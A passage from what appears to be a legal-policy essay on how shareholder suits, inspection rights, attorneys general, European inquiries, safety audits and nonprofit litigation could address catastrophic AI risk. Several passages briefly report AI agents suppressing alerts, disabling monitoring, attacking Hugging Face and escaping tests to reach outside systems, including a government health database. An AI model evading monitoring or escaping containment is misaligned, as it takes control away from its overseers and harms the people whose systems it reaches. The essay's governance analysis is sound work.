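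Directors have less legal protection when the same failure happens again. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that evidence of ineffective controls can be a red flag even without an explicit report of wrongdoing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Directors who read a report like that after an attack like the one in July have been warned of a specific danger. If they did nothing and agents escaped again, shareholders could compare them to the Boeing directors who allegedly accepted managers' assurances after the first 737 MAX crash.

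## Whether a tool that waits for harm can deal with catastrophic risk

Shareholders can learn from one failure and sue over the next only if people and companies can recover from the first. Hugging Face stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents and stayed in business, but a model that helped someone start a pandemic might kill millions of people the first time. A lawsuit can do little after such a disaster, so its value depends on how much the prospect of being sued changes what directors do beforehand.

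### Why directors might act early

Directors have personal reasons to worry about a lawsuit before anyone files one. Aneiros and Woody, in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect*, explain that a company typically cannot reimburse its directors for what they pay in a derivative suit, though the directors' insurance may cover them. Insurers used to treat the chief financial officer as the main manager of risk, but they now focus on the board. Before selling a policy, an insurer can ask how often the directors discuss safety, which puts pressure on them before any accident.

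Directors can also learn from a competitor's lawsuit and check their own company for the same weakness. Shapira notes that Boeing, Facebook and Blue Bell at first controlled how the media described their failures. Lawsuits then brought out internal documents, and judges explained what had gone wrong. In the opioid cases, judges pointed out that other distributors had been much better than Walmart and AmerisourceBergen at spotting suspicious orders.

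AI developers have good reason to study one another's mistakes. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry.

Small failures often come before large ones. Blue Bell had positive listeria tests before anyone died, and Boeing's first 737 MAX crash came months before its second. If AI follows the same pattern, incidents like the Hugging Face attack will give shareholders and regulators several chances to demand improvements before a catastrophe.

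There is also a case for making shareholders show some grounds for suspicion first. The Delaware Supreme Court's main reason in Seinfeld was the cost of needless searches. Shapira adds that lawyers with enough documents will always find something that makes a board look bad. Judges who know what happened later then struggle not to blame the directors for missing it. A right to search without suspicion would probably produce more suits of this kind.

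### Have boards changed?

Shapira writes that boards now give more attention to compliance than ever and document their discussions meticulously, so he expects the success rate of oversight suits to stop rising. But he provides no figures with the claim, and the success rate could also fall if boards had only learned to keep better minutes.

Boeing is the clearest example of a changed board. Its new safety committee met often, but a door plug still came off one of its planes. The case is good evidence that a lawsuit can change what directors discuss, but not that it makes aircraft safer.

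Oversight suits can discourage reform. Boeing's board set up a safety committee after the second crash, and the judge treated this as a sign that the board had lacked a proper system before. Walmart promised better controls when it settled its opioid cases, and shareholders used the promise against its directors in the same way. Shapira worries that directors will learn to offer regulators larger payments instead of reforms, since reforms can be used against them personally and shareholders fund the payments.

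The lessons also arrive slowly. Shapira observes that the suits following the 2019 Blue Bell ruling concerned conduct going back to the early 2010s. AI developers release new models every few months, so a ruling about one model may come after the company has released several newer generations.

A better test of deterrence would compare safety violations at Delaware companies with those at similar companies elsewhere, before and after 2019. Even that would provide little evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

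### The public's loss and the shareholders' loss

The economist Steven Shavell set out the general theory in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Whether liability works better than safety rules set in advance depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

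AI developers know their models better than regulators do, which favours liability over rules set in advance. Liability also costs fairly little while nothing goes wrong. But a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, and victims may be unable to prove which model was involved. Both problems are reasons to set rules in advance.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is $100 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the $1 trillion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion. The table keeps the 1% chance and changes the size of the harm.

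| Harm if it happens | Expected cost to society | Most that shareholders can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

If every victim could sue and win, fear of liability could in principle make shareholders want as much caution as the public does for disasters causing up to $1 trillion in damage. Shareholders lose nothing more when the damage exceeds that amount. Some of the harms that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic are well within what a large developer could pay.

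Suppose the company can remove the $10 trillion risk by spending $30 billion. Society would be $70 billion better off on average, but shareholders would be at least $20 billion worse off. The directors may still spend the money, because the business judgment rule protects cautious decisions as well as risky ones. But an oversight suit is unlikely to force them to spend it unless a law requires the precaution.

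Suing the directors afterwards wouldn't cover the harm to society, because the suit recovers only the company's loss, and the directors couldn't pay even that. If they and their insurers could pay $500 million in total, a 1% chance of losing it would be an expected loss of $5 million, compared with an expected cost to society of $100 billion.

The companies themselves also have little insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, enough to pay 0.003% of a $10 trillion loss. More recently, National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reported that insurers were drafting broad exclusions for AI and advised companies to check for them in several kinds of policy, including those that cover directors.

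Nuclear power raised the same difficulty decades ago. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1957 American law that caps the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can obtain. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage a reactor can do.

A catastrophe might destroy the developer that caused it. The claim against its directors could continue, as happened at Teligent, where the bankruptcy administrator took over a shareholder's suit. But the administrator would then control the case, and creditors would normally be paid before shareholders. In the worst disasters, there might be no working courts to hear the claim.

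### When the risk pays

Shareholders may also gain from taking the risk. If releasing the model in the example earned the company an extra $50 billion, then on average its shareholders would be at least $40 billion better off and society would be $50 billion worse off, even after counting the profit.

Anthropic's investors face a milder version of this conflict. CBS News points out that AI companies' value depends on the continued spread of a technology that its developers say could cause worldwide harm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, which the company says it must do to keep up with its rivals.

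Large index funds have a reason to want more caution. A fund that owns a slice of every listed company would lose money across its whole portfolio in a $10 trillion disaster. But Delaware directors don't have to manage a company for the benefit of its shareholders' other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that they did.

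Changing what directors have to pay might help a little. Shapira thinks judges should refuse to subtract the company's profits from lawbreaking when they calculate damages, and he mentions Cynthia Williams's proposal to put the money into a fund for the people who were injured. He also argues that shareholders seeking to recover executives' performance pay from a period of lawbreaking need not prove that the breach caused the company a loss. That could matter at an AI developer whose executives earn large rewards for growth. But the shareholder would still have to prove bad faith, and the amount of pay at stake doesn't reflect how great the danger is.

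### Other ways to get information early

The harm a company could do to the public can exceed what its shareholders could lose, so it makes sense to look for ways to get information that do not depend on a lawsuit over a loss. The table compares the main options, some of which already exist and some of which are proposals. Two come from European company law.

| Route | What it could reveal | Who controls it | Suspicion of wrongdoing needed |
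|---|---|---|---|
| Looser inspection test | Some board minutes and papers | Shareholders ask and a judge settles disputes | Little or none |
| Shareholder proposal | A report that the board agrees to write | The board, after a non-binding vote | None |
| Public benefit statement | The company's account of how it serves its stated benefit | The board | None |
| Public benefit suit | Internal documents, if the case gets far enough | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Yes, that directors failed to balance the interests they must consider |
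| Attorney general's subpoena | Emails, test results and other internal records | The attorney general | Little or none |
| German special audit | An auditor's report on particular events | A majority of votes, or a court | None for a majority, serious for a minority |
| Dutch inquiry | An investigator's report on how the company is run | A specialist court | Good reason to doubt that it is run properly |
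| Required safety reports and audits | Whatever the law specifies | Lawmakers, the developer and any outside auditor | None |

### A looser test for inspection

Delaware's judges could revive the compromise they considered in Seinfeld and let a shareholder with little evidence see a few records. For example, they could let any shareholder in a company that does dangerous work ask once a year for the parts of the board's minutes about safety. The company could prepare one set of papers for everyone, which would answer much of the objection about cost.

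Board minutes would show whether directors were discussing a danger, but probably not what the engineers had found. The company would also choose what to black out, at least until somebody went to court. Delaware's legislature has just narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect company records.

For cases that journalists uncover first, Borden proposes that judges presume the directors acted in bad faith. This would make a suit easier to win, but it would not give shareholders access to records any sooner.

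### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders in a listed company can propose a resolution for the annual meeting, such as a request that the board publish a report on dangerous test results. Federal Rule 14a-8 requires the company to print an eligible proposal in the papers it sends to all shareholders before the vote. The proposer needs no evidence of wrongdoing, but must have owned enough shares for long enough. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares when they listed would have to wait until November 2027 to submit a proposal.

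Shareholder proposals aren't legally binding, so a successful vote does not force the company to publish anything, although companies can feel pressure to take proposals seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). Boards sometimes agree to part of a request in return for its withdrawal, so a proposal can produce a report without a vote. The pressure is weaker at Meta or Anthropic, where the founders have enough votes to defeat a proposal.

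Shareholders may soon lose the rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish on September 16, 2026. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that it never had the authority to make the rule and that state law should decide the matter. It also thinks the rule has become a means of bargaining with companies. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, unless state law or the company's own rules said otherwise, shareholders could still raise a proposal at the meeting but would generally have to send out their own voting papers. At a large company, that costs shareholders far more than adding a few paragraphs to the company's mailing.

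The rule should survive through the 2027 round of annual meetings, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in 2026, 19% fewer than the year before, and 398 went to a vote. Proposals on social issues fell by about a third, perhaps because companies can now exclude them more easily. In November 2025, SEC staff stopped advising on whether companies could exclude proposals, so shareholders who object to an exclusion have to sue.

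Shareholders filed six suits in 2026 over proposals that companies had left out of their proxy statements, after filing hardly any in the previous fifty years. In one, New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a request for figures on the diversity of its workforce. AT&T had argued that the request concerned ordinary business, but it quickly settled and included the proposal. An AI developer could make the same objection to a proposal about safety tests, but the objection would be harder to defend if the company had already warned investors that AI could threaten humanity.

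### Public benefit reports and suits

OpenAI and Anthropic have an extra duty to report because they are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires such a company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and facts based on those standards. But the board picks the standards, so it could report how many safety tests the company ran and leave out the most alarming result, unless the charter or bylaws required an outside standard.

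Shareholders can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against those other interests. At a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, that was about 24,100 shares at the offering price, which a pension fund could easily hold. The statute does not expressly require the company to have lost money, so shareholders might be able to ask a court for an order before any harm occurs.

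Shareholders would probably struggle to win a claim against directors who weighed a catastrophic risk and accepted it. The law protects such a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A claim would be hard to win against a board that read the safety test results and explained why it went ahead. The people at risk cannot bring this claim unless they own shares.

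### Attorneys general

State attorneys general can get much more information than shareholders can. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court said that a federal agency may investigate because it suspects that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not". Attorneys general have similar powers under state law, though the limits vary. With a subpoena, they can obtain an engineer's emails about a test that the board never discussed.

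But the public cannot make an attorney general use these powers. For example, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reports that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to compel OpenAI to produce documents about possible conflicts of interest in a contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras. Even when an official obtains documents, outsiders may not see them unless they become public in court.

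Attorneys general can also ask a court to act before a disaster. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. In September the state asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A group of eight states sued in October for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

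OpenAI replied to Florida that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards and would rather see rules for the whole industry. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General also names Sam Altman, the chief executive, and alleges that he personally directed safety policy for ChatGPT in Florida. Unlike a shareholder's oversight suit, Florida's case is about harm to the public and does not depend on a loss to OpenAI.

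### Investigations in Germany and the Netherlands

German company law lets shareholders appoint a special auditor to investigate how managers handled a particular matter. A majority at the general meeting can appoint one without suspecting wrongdoing. If the majority refuses, shareholders with at least 1% of the capital, or shares with a nominal value of at least €100,000, can ask a court to appoint one. They must show facts that justify a suspicion of dishonesty or a gross breach of the law or the company's constitution. This test seems stricter than Delaware's, where possible mismanagement is enough.

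The auditor can examine the company's books and question its managers, so the investigation can go well beyond board papers. The report goes into the public commercial register, although a court can let the company withhold some facts to protect its important interests. In Delaware, by contrast, a shareholder who wins an inspection usually has to keep the records confidential.

The Dutch system would better serve a shareholder worried about a danger that breaks no law. A specialist court in Amsterdam, the Enterprise Chamber, can order an inquiry if there are well-founded reasons to doubt that a company's policy or conduct is sound. The shareholder does not have to show that anyone broke the law or that the company lost money. An engineer's report on a dangerous storage tank might be enough if the board had never properly considered it. At a large listed company, applicants must hold 1% of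 the capital or shares worth €20 million.

Besides shareholders, trade unions can apply for an investigation, and so can the advocate general, a public official, if the public interest requires it. The court can also suspend directors or appoint temporary ones while the case continues. This procedure is probably the closest any of these systems comes to an investigation on behalf of the people at risk.

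Neither system covers a Delaware company, but Delaware could borrow from them. A neutral investigator could read a dangerous test report in full and tell shareholders whether the board had dealt with it, without giving them details that might help an attacker. But such investigations are expensive, and somebody still has to know enough to ask for one.

### Safety reports and audits

A law that requires every large developer to report on safety avoids this last problem, because nobody has to suspect anything first. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all require some reporting, and Illinois's SB 315 combines safety reports with audits. The information disclosed depends on what lawmakers require. Developers write their own reports, but an auditor with access to the underlying tests can check whether a report matches them. Shareholders could then cite any serious mismatch in an inspection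 demand.

Kierans and colleagues favour detailed safety records from the start of development, because a model may be dangerous before release. A company might use its best model internally for months to speed up its own research, without regulators being able to see it. They argue that good records would also help careful companies, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if the rest of the industry does less. In their example, a court in 1932 held a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio, although few tugs carried one.

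Audits can also give false comfort. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance had allowed people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge. An AI auditor could confirm that a company had run every required test without checking whether those tests were adequate. The risk is greater if the company chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

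### A lawsuit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked a California court to act before a catastrophe happens. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate order barring the companies from building or releasing anything more capable than their best current models. They also want to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own, according to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*.

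The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. As evidence, they cite AI agents that escaped from tests and reached outside systems, including a government health database. They also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4 (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

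These warnings may be more useful here than in an inspection demand, because the seriousness of the danger is part of what the nonprofits need to prove. They don't have to show that a director acted in bad faith or that a company lost money.

The plaintiffs must show an injury of their own, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) gives that argument some support. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue under this law if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission. The companies may also find it difficult to blame their models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a state law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm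 autonomously.

The groups still seem unlikely to get the order they want. California passed SB 53 to regulate the most advanced models, so the companies can argue that lawmakers chose to permit their development under certain rules. The past break-ins did limited damage, so the judge would have to rely heavily on predictions. It is also unclear how a court would decide whether a new model was "more capable" than the last one if it was better at mathematics but worse at finding security flaws. An order against five companies would also leave their competitors free to continue.

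A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, might be more realistic. The suit could also bring out information even without a freeze. In California, the parties can generally begin discovery before the judge has decided whether the complaint is legally sufficient, although the judge can postpone it. The nonprofits might therefore obtain internal test reports that a shareholder with an inspection right could not, probably under a confidentiality order. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* noted that nothing had changed for users of the companies' existing products when the groups filed.

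Others are using the courts to push in the opposite direction. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they think this breaks competition law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean the company won't do so unless the rest of the industry does too.
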